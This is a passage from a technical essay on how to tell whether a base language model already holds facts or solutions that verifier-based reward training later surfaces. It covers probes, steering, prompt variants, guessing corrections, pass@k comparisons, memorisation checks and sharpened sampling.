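A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the model's answers. Hewitt and Liang note that if the internal states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Testing on new facts excludes the extreme case, where the probe relies only on the input, because it cannot infer who makes an unfamiliar bus from its name. But the model might encode only that the B58 is a bus and that Volvo Buses makes buses, and the probe might combine the two into an answer that the model itself never forms.

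To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers can change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. Let $\hat{w}$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$, and erasing removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \hat{w}, \qquad h_{\text{erased}} = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

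If steering along a direction makes the gold answer more likely, that direction can influence what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering led models to answer correctly where they had failed. An audit would need to compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. It should also measure the effect on the matched false answer, because a direction that merely promotes well-known names would make both answers more likely.

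Erasing the direction tests whether the model relies on it in normal use. If accuracy falls more than it does after erasing a random direction, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Evaluators can train a new probe on the altered states, and if it still works, those states still contain the information.

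Ashuach et al. and Villuri et al. both describe their probe results as correlational, but Villuri et al. have indirect evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. The direction from which the model computes its "YES" and "NO" scores separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the best probe direction in their smallest model, and just as well as the best probe direction in the four-billion-parameter model.

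An audit of a verifier doesn't strictly need to prove that the model used a fact, because even an unused fact came from the model and not from the verifier.

### Why a probe may miss stored knowledge

A probe may find nothing because it was applied to the wrong layer. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, probes on the smallest model had an AUC of at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 onward. The best layer may also differ between kinds of fact, so an evaluator who uses one layer for all of them could miss some.

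The choice of which token to probe can matter just as much. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong immediately after the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. On mathematics problems, moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the last token of the answer raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral 7B and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama 3 8B. With short answers, the two positions are close together, so the choice matters less.

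A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly, though this seems to be a minor cause of misses so far. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiments with small neural networks as probes and got similar results. *Refit the Probe* reports similar results for small models trained on formal tasks. Network probes gained a few points at most, and generally did worse where the linear probe was already weak. Networks also memorise more easily than linear probes, so a higher score from a network needs a stricter random-label control.

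A probe trained on too few labels can miss a signal that is present. Hewitt and Liang found that probes predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on became much less accurate when trained on less data. Evaluators can check for this problem by training the probe on half of the data. If the score hardly changes, as in Gekhman and colleagues' study, more labels of the same kind would probably not help.

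The choice of training questions matters too. If the model doesn't know who wrote a book, its hidden states may contain nothing that separates the right author from a wrong one except popularity and style. Training on many such questions adds noise and encourages the probe to rely on the shortcuts that the controls are meant to exclude. Training only on questions that the model answered correctly, as Gekhman and colleagues did, avoids this. However, the resulting probe might miss facts that the model holds but never writes, if the model encodes those facts differently.

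## Asking in other ways: training-like context, reasoning and partial answers

An evaluator who can't read a model's hidden states, or who suspects that a probe has missed a fact, can instead change the prompt and check whether the base model writes the gold answer. But a prompt that helps a model recall the answer can also help it guess. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they reveal about the answer.

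| Method | What the model gets | How it could succeed without holding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question in new words | Guessing, if it sees many wordings |
| Examples in the prompt | Other questions with their answers | Copying answers that recur |
| Source-like text | Facts from around the answer | Inferring the answer from them |
| Reasoning first | Room to work before answering | Deriving the answer from other facts |
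| Multiple choice | The answer among wrong options | Guessing or ruling options out |
| First token | The start of the answer | Completing the hint |

Reasoning is hard to place, because the evaluator supplies no information but the model may work out an answer that it never stored.

A simple formula corrects for such successes. Suppose the model holds the answers to a share $h$ of the questions and the method finds all of them. Suppose it also gets a share $g$ of the remaining questions right, by inference or luck. The observed success rate $s$ is then

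$$s = h + (1-h)\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right and guessing gives 25%, the estimate of $h$ is 60%. If the method also misses some answers the model holds, the true share is higher. With every method, the hard part is estimating $g$.

### Paraphrases and examples

Calderon and colleagues wrote two versions of every question, one close to Wikipedia's phrasing and one more conversational. One question about the Scottish band Love and Money asked for the bassist who formed it "along with three former members of Friends Again" in the first version and "with the three guys from Friends Again" in the second. They compared the versions in 104 tests, covering 13 models with and without reasoning, and none of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

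So success rates were similar on average, but a model could still fail on different questions under each wording. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which introduces benchmarks with many prompts per fact, reports that language models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. Trying many wordings therefore finds more of the facts a model holds, but also more lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer under each of 20 wordings, and the guesses are independent, it has a 64% chance of being right at least once. Evaluators should choose the wordings in advance and require the gold answer under most of them.

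A paraphrase also shouldn't introduce a false premise, because the model may go along with it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) presented falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva 7B, an Italian model. The model went along with the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

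Example questions with short answers help set the reply's format, but they can also suggest answers. If two of five examples have the answer "Columbia Records", the model may give that name for an artist it has learned nothing about. The examples' answers should therefore differ from those of the audited questions, and evaluators should use the same examples throughout.

### Prompts found by search

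Evaluators can search for the prompt that gets the most correct answers on a set of labelled questions, instead of writing prompts by hand. Researchers first did this with fill-in-the-blank tests. They treated a model's accuracy as a lower bound on the number of facts it had stored, so a better prompt would give a tighter bound.

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) replaced the words of the prompt with lists of numbers that a training procedure could adjust. Their method predicted a further 6.4% of the facts in LAMA, a benchmark of factual recall. But they questioned whether the result was still a lower bound on what the model knew, because the prompts might have picked up facts from the data used to train them. They ran control experiments to separate learning facts from learning to recall them.

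Suppose "Volvo" is the answer to half of the training questions about manufacturers. A search for the most accurate prompt will favour prompts that make "Volvo" likely for any vehicle, and these will also succeed on new questions about Volvos, even if the model has stored nothing about them. Holding out the test facts doesn't prevent this, because the same answers recur in the test questions. The problem is worse when the prompt is made of adjustable numbers than when it is chosen from ordinary sentences. Five prompt positions with 4,096 numbers each give the search 20,480 numbers to adjust, about five times as many as a linear probe has on a model of that size.

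A searched prompt therefore needs the same controls as a probe. These include using different gold answers for the search questions and the audited questions, and repeating the search on a copy of the model with random parameters. Picking the best of fifty handwritten prompts by their score on the audited questions is a milder form of the same mistake.

### Text resembling the original source

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts, using ten tasks per fact. In two tasks, the model saw the original text up to just before the answer. In the other eight, it answered two direct questions, two reverse questions, and a multiple-choice version of each, all without that text.

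Each model gave eight responses per task at a temperature of 1. It passed a task if more than half of the responses that the judge model could mark as right or wrong were right. The researchers then applied two rules:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two source-like tasks, without reasoning.
- It *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions without the source text. The researchers measured this both with and without reasoning.

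The figures below are percentages of facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
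| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5.2 fell slightly short of the 95–98% that Calderon and colleagues report for frontier models. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

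The two rules exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because storage requires one success and recall requires four. A model that passed every task with a probability of 90%, independently and regardless of the source text, would pass at least one of two tasks for 99% of facts, but all four for only 66%. Real results are not independent, so this doesn't explain the whole gap, but it shows how much the rules alone could contribute.

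The second rule is also too strict for auditing a verifier. The verifier improved the answer to one question, so it doesn't matter whether the model can answer the reverse question, which has a different gold answer. GPT-5 passed both direct wordings for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%, so its recall gap is about half as large on direct questions alone.

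### Whether the source text lets a model infer the answer

The text about Love and Money mentions the year, the city and three other band members, then stops just before the bassist's name. A model that has stored other facts about the Glasgow music scene might infer the name without having stored who formed the band.

Calderon and colleagues took three precautions against guessing: the answer never appeared in the preceding text, a language model had screened out answers that were easy to guess, and reasoning was turned off. These precautions limit guessing but don't measure how much of it remains.

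Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed a source-like task for 14.3% of the facts, so it cannot have guessed successfully at a higher rate than that. If GPT-5's guessing rate $g$ were also 14.3%, the formula would put the share of facts it had stored at 94.5%, close to the measured 95.3%. GPT-5 is probably much better at guessing, but even with $g$ at 50% the share would be 91%. It would fall to about 53% only if GPT-5 could guess nine out of ten of the answers it had not stored. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5 had stored most of these facts, although it may have inferred some of the answers.

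A direct control would use articles about events after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have stored these facts, so its success rate on them would estimate $g$. Hayes and colleagues' test with unseen emails works the same way. The new articles should resemble the old ones in subject and length, because some kinds of text make the answer easier to guess than others.

Source-like text doesn't suit every question. If the question is who made the Volvo B58, any text that identifies the bus also reveals the answer, because the manufacturer's name is part of the article's title.

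### Reasoning before answering

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly known, but only about 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. This suggests that the models weren't mainly deriving answers from other facts, since their success would then probably depend less on whether they had stored the fact itself.

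This comparison suggests recall rather than inference, but it isn't conclusive. There were only about 100 facts that GPT-5 had not encoded, so its recovery rate for them is based on fewer than 20 successes. Facts that a model can reproduce with help are also likely to be easier in general, and the model may know more related facts from which to infer them.

Calderon and colleagues also checked whether reasoning only made the answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of eight was right. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct response and also the share with almost all responses correct. More varied guessing cannot explain the second increase. But when they prompted Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to think step by step, occasional successes became more common and consistent ones less common.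 One correct answer among several reasoning attempts is therefore weak evidence of recall, especially for a model not trained to reason.

Even a model that fails after reasoning may hold the answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that they don't reason in the way that best helps recall unless the prompt tells them to think step by step. It also reports that reward training can improve this recall. When such training raises accuracy, the model may have learned from the verifier how to search its memory better without learning the facts themselves.

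### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that seem to need no intermediate steps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. The questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

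The researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified. The increase was often larger when $k$ was large.

Qwen's result is hard to interpret because its sampling settings differed between the modes. The top-p cut-off was 0.8 with reasoning off and 0.95 with reasoning on, so the stricter cut-off may have excluded some of the answers that seemed unreachable without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes, so its gain is better evidence.

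Reasoning probably didn't help mainly by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions needed only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the rest. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two other explanations.

One possible reason reasoning helps is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. A test of this replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it matched the original's length. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning reached about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. The meaningless text therefore seems to account for most of the gain for single answers, although it never fully matched real reasoning across many samples.

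Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the improvement didn't come just from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler improved results until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, and then results got worse.

Filler is useful for an audit because it contains no facts. If it makes a model give the gold answer reliably, the answer almost certainly came from the model's parameters. A single success is less convincing. In one example, Gemini answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, then gave the correct year, 2018, after the filler. A guess could easily be one year off in one attempt and right in the next.

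The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from Gemini's reasoning, removed those that only repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the model a list of the rest. With reasoning off, the list helped considerably more than filler of the same length. When the list replaced the reasoning, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning.

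These lists could still name the answer, as long as no statement linked it to the question. A stricter version that removed every mention of the answer helped less, but still clearly more than filler, so leaked names explain only part of the effect.

A list of facts can also help a model by ruling out wrong answers. Gemini failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when given a list of the first nine. When given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped Gemini retrieve the tenth name, but it also eliminated nine wrong ones. An evaluator could separate the two effects by supplying related facts that don't exclude any likely answer.

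False facts in the reasoning seem to have the opposite effect. The researchers used a model with web search to check each fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when every fact was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. An audit should therefore sample several lines of reasoning, because a false fact in one can hide an answer that the model holds.

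A verifier can therefore also help without judging the final answer. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts that recalled facts and got them all right raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Gemini still produced the answers, but choosing which attempts to trust required web search.

### Multiple choice

Like P(True), multiple-choice questions test recognition, but they show the correct answer alongside wrong ones. Calderon and colleagues gave each question three plausible wrong options and put the correct answer in each of the four positions twice over eight attempts. A model that guesses at random on each attempt would get more than half of the eight right only 2.7% of the time.

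But models often repeat the same guess. If a model always picks the most famous name on the list, its eight answers to a question will be either all right or all wrong. With four equally plausible options, it will pass one question in four this way. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the model will probably pick the same name.

Partial knowledge makes guessing even easier. The Love and Money question asks for the bassist who joined three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that knows Grant and Kerr were two of those three members has only two options left, so it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if it has no idea who the bassist was. If it gets 70% of such questions right, the formula gives an estimate of 40%, rather than the 60% it would give for a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

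Evaluators can measure this by asking the same model to choose among the options with the distinguishing part of the question removed. They can also use many more wrong options, as in the candidate sets for K*. Multiple choice is most useful when a model fails. If the model consistently chooses a wrong answer over the gold one, that is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than failing to produce the name unaided.

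### The first token of the answer

Sok and colleagues gave 16 instruction-tuned models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the gold answer to questions from three English sets. This reveals the whole answer when it is only one token long, so their main results include only longer answers.

With the cue, each model corrected between about a fifth and a half of its errors. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 46.7% of its 3,058 errors and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The correction rate was above 40% for most models and hardly changed with size among the larger ones. Accuracy also rose for every model in all seven languages of a multilingual test.

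The gain depended on which token the researchers supplied. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points. For two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7–15 points. The generic opening "Given the question, my answer is:" had almost no effect on the smaller model's accuracy. These controls show that not every opening helps, but they don't show that the models held the answers, because a correct hint would also help a model that is only guessing.

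Sok and colleagues illustrate this objection with the host city of the 1900 Olympics. A model told that the name starts with "P" could guess "Paris" without knowing where the Games took place, because it only needs to know which large cities begin with that letter.

They offer two pieces of indirect evidence against this. If the cue worked mainly by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer in the dataset starts with its token. They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones, and compared the cue with a perfect choice among completions of those likely tokens. The cue did better by about 8 points when only one answer started with its token, and by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did. But the number of answers in a dataset that share a token is a rough measure of how many a model would consider. For the Olympics question, "P"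 leaves few plausible cities even if hundreds of answers in the dataset start with it.

The other evidence is that the models could often reach the same answers by reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 reasoning attempts was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue fixed, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat a correct attempt as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without reasoning, to exclude inference and educated guesses. The overlap may be partly because some questions are easier to guess, with a hint or with 16 tries.

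### The crossed-cue control

A better test compares the correct start of an answer with an equally plausible wrong one. Sok and colleagues paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. They tried each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. If the two answers were Paris and London, for example, each question might be tried with "P" and with "L".

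Every token was therefore correct for one question and wrong for the other. This cancels out effects of the token alone, such as "Leon" leading to "Leonardo" whatever the question. The researchers included only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They also matched the two starts so that, before any cue, neither was more than about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

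Both cues usually made the model change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 74% of questions after the correct start and 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is not a sign of recognition. The researchers instead measured how confidently the model continued, using the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens.

If the cue only hinted at the type of answer, the model should continue the correct start more confidently half of the time. The four models tested did so more often, at 60.0% for Gemma 3 12B, 64.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 66.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from at least 1,485 questions, so chance cannot explain the difference from 50%.

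The margin is modest, however. Suppose that a model always favours the correct start when it recognises it and otherwise chooses between the two at random. With $g$ at 50%, the formula gives a recognition rate of 20% for Gemma and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. Luck would then account for two-thirds of the cases where Gemma favoured the correct start and half of those where Llama did. The result supports the claim that models recognise some starts they would not have produced, but it does not show which ones.

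Confidence was more informative when the correct start led to the right answer. With the correct start, 30.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers exactly matched the gold answer or an alias. When the researchers chose the more confident of the two continuations, 25.3% matched. The wrong start almost never produced a correct answer, so this method must have selected the correct start in about 84% of the cases where that start led to the right answer. Part of this is automatic, because a start that nearly determines the answer makes the continuation both more accurate and more confident. The model had also answered 15.3% of these questions correctly without a cue, in wordings that began differently.

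A model may also recognise the correct start of an answer without knowing the answer. For example, if it knows only that the city is French and associates "P" with Paris, it would continue "P" more confidently than "L". When the researchers matched the questions by narrower types, such as city or country, Llama 3.1 8B still favoured the correct starts in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 72.2% for the broader types. This rules out some forms of partial knowledge, but two matched cities may still be in different countries.

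The model also couldn't reliably use this preference to find the answer on its own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the completions. But the model was usually more confident when continuing from its original first character than from the one that led to the correct answer. A verifier that picks the right completion from such a list therefore contributes a choice that selecting by the model's confidence would usually have missed.

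### When success under a new prompt counts as latent recall

A success counts as latent recall of a particular answer if it meets four conditions:

1. The evaluator chose the prompt without using the audited answer. Any labelled questions used to choose it have different gold answers.
2. The base model gives the gold answer in more than half of at least eight fresh responses.
3. The prompt contains neither the answer nor any part of it, and the answer doesn't follow from facts in the prompt or in the model's reasoning.
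4. The same kind of prompt rarely produces correct answers to similar questions whose answers the model cannot have stored, such as questions about later events.

The second condition removes lucky samples, and the fourth is needed because a model can make the same good guess every time. Paraphrases, fixed examples and filler text can meet all four conditions fairly easily. Source-like text and real reasoning can also meet them, but the third condition then requires checking each text.

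Multiple choice and first-token cues always fail the third condition, so they cannot establish that a model held a particular answer. They can still support an estimate for a group of questions. Suppose a verifier fixed 200 answers, and the base model picks the gold answer from four options for 130 of them. If it picks the gold answer 30% of the time when the distinguishing part of the question is missing, the formula estimates that the model could already recognise 50% of the answers, or about 100.

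## When the answer comes after a chain of reasoning

A model can answer most factual questions immediately, but it usually has to work through a mathematics problem first, and the probability of the gold answer then depends on the working. If an evaluator puts the gold answer directly after the problem, the gold log-probability measures only how likely the model is to guess the answer. That probability can be close to zero even for a model that solves the problem easily.

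The relevant probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning $z$ that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z)$$

There are too many possible chains to sum over all of them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the sum by sampling chains from the model, appending the gold answer to each one and averaging the probabilities the model assigns to that answer.

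For code, evaluators instead sample whole programs and count how many pass the tests. The probability of one reference program is little evidence of whether the model already had a solution, because many other programs pass the same tests.

### Why averaging logarithms goes wrong

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 chains of reasoning, and the gold answer's probability is 0.9 after five of them and 0.001 after the other 95. The average probability is (5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.001)/100, or about 0.046. If the evaluator averages the logarithms instead and converts the result back, the estimate is about 0.0014, which is 33 times too low. The correct average implies a 95% chance that at least one of 64 samples contains the answer, whereas the log-based estimate implies 9%.

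Averaging logarithms can never give too high a result, because of Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \operatorname{E}_z\big[P(a \mid q, z)\big] \;\ge\; \operatorname{E}_z\big[\log P(a \mid q, z)\big]$$

The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so bad chains pull the average logarithm down sharply but hardly affect the average probability. If the 95 bad chains gave the answer a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the true average would still be 0.045, but the average logarithm would correspond to a probability of about two in a million. The average logarithm equals the logarithm of the average probability only if every chain gives the answer the same probability.

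Even the correct average is unreliable with few samples. In this example, a sample of eight chains has no good ones 66% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.001. If it has exactly one, the estimate is 0.113, more than twice the true value. The evaluator would need 90 chains for a 99% chance of including at least one good one.

Rare chains are a problem for reward training too. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the best-of-N limit to the groups of answers that a model writes during training. If a type of chain has a probability of 0.001, at most 1% of groups of ten answers will contain one, so the verifier can rarely reward it.

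### Success rate and gold log-probability can move apart

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. One version of the training rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded each chain according to the log-probability it gave to the gold answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B on one of the sets, DeepScaleR, with success rates in percent and log-probabilities per answer token:

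| | Base model | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy success | 14.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| Success at temperature 1 | 11.0 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| Gold log-probability, one chain | −2.57 | −3.55 | −0.59 |
| Gold log-probability, 32 chains | not reported | −2.38 | −0.56 |

Rewarding correct answers nearly tripled the success rate under greedy decoding, but the one-chain log-probability of the correct answer fell. This can happen when a model becomes more certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose the correct answers to two questions each have a probability of 0.2 before training, and 0.9 and 0.0001 afterwards. The average success rate rises from 20% to 45%, but the average log-probability falls from −1.6 to −4.7.

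The fall in the table is uncertain, because a one-chain estimate is too low for a model whose chains vary in quality, and there is no 32-chain figure for the base model. The fall also occurred in only one of the four combinations of model and problem set. The comparison between the two trained models is more reliable. They have almost the same success rate with greedy decoding, but their 32-chain log-probabilities are far apart, and the model with the better log-probability is right less often at temperature 1.

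An average log-probability over a whole test set is a poor measure of how many answers a model can reach, so evaluators should estimate the probability for each question separately.

### Giving both models many tries

After a complete chain, a model usually has little doubt about its final answer, so evaluators can simply sample whole solutions and count the correct ones. Yue and colleagues did this to compare base and trained models by pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, their estimate is

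$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, using a standard reward-training algorithm called GRPO. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, an easier set of 500. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

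| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 training steps, the model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve an Omni-MATH problem in one try. But with 256 tries per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model did.

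Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones. However, when they compared six training algorithms on MATH-500, all six trained models solved more problems than the base model with 256 tries per problem, though by at most six problems.

Results on individual problems support their conclusion more directly. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME24), a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On about 50 coding problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one the base model had not.

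Pass@k can also detect new abilities. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 still scored well above its base model as the number of tries rose. So the base models' success against reward-trained models is not an automatic result of using pass@k.

### Lucky guesses

With enough tries, a model can get an answer right without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 tries per problem for AIME24. With that many tries, a program that guessed random numbers in this range would get about 64% of the problems right, or 19 out of 30, which is as many as the trained model solved. Models don't guess this randomly, but we can't rule out guessing from the number of solved problems alone.

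Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had a valid chain for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

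They also removed problems that were easy to guess. They had the base model answer each one many times without reasoning, and dropped those it got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of tries. This left 18 of the 30 AIME24 problems, and the comparison between the two models was much the same. The coding results are further evidence against guessing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

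Judging whether a chain is valid can be difficult. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to one problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up a valid equation, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four ownership totals, and 805 instead of 905 when it adds 437 and 468. The two errors cancel, so its answer, 73, is correct. This may be a coincidence, but the competition that the problem comes from took place months before Qwen2.5 was released, so the answer may also have been in the model's training data.

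### Memorised problems

Evaluators can test for memorisation by giving the base model only the first part of a problem, perhaps 60%, and letting it continue. The town problem states that 195 residents own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Nobody could work out the 562 from the words before it, so a model that continues with the right item and number has almost certainly seen the problem. Evaluators can also ask for the answer to the incomplete problem. If the model consistently replies "73" without all the numbers it needs, it is probably remembering the answer.

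Evaluators can calculate the probability of the exact continuation in a single pass, as with the emails in Hayes and colleagues' study. They should run the same test on newly written problems as a control.

A model that can't complete the text of a problem may still have been trained on that problem. Its training data may have included a translation, or it may have memorized the answer without the exact wording. Changing a number in the problem gives another check, because a model that relies on memory may still give the old answer.

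The verifier still gets no credit for supplying an answer the base model has memorised. However, the model's success is then evidence only that it held that answer, not that it could solve similar problems. Memorised problems also raise the base model's pass@k, which can make reward training appear to add less than it does.

### How likely the trained model's solutions already were

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME24 problems, they took 16 responses from each model and calculated each response's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is one divided by the length-normalised probability, so more likely responses have lower values. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own responses. This means the base model assigned their tokens, on average, probabilities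 at least as high as those of the tokens it usually writes.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, partly because it comes from only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are unlikely. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 0.001 makes the whole response 1,000 times less likely than if the model were certain of that token, but it raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

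### Sampling likely solutions without a verifier

If reward training mainly favours responses that are already likely under the base model, sampling from the base model differently should produce much of the same gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the base model's probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescaling the results to sum to one. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

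Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier example, token A has a probability of 0.6, split evenly over three continuations, and token B has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with A 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete responses are raised to the fourth power instead, it starts with B 84% of the time, because B leads to the most likely response.

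It is impossible in practice to calculate the sharpened probabilities of all responses, so Karan and Du approximated them. The model writes 192 tokens, and then the procedure picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^4\, g(x \mid x')}{p(x)^4\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability of a text and $g(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. After ten such steps, the model writes another 192 tokens and the process repeats. The whole procedure uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, but no verifier and no training.

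The figures below are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt. The reward training used only mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
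| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, sharpened sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from reward training on MATH-500. Low temperature alone recovered 67% of the gain for one model and 54% for the other, so a large part of it comes from avoiding unlikely tokens. Sharpened sampling did better than reward training on HumanEval, but this comparison is less informative because the training didn't include code and made Phi-3.5-mini worse at coding.

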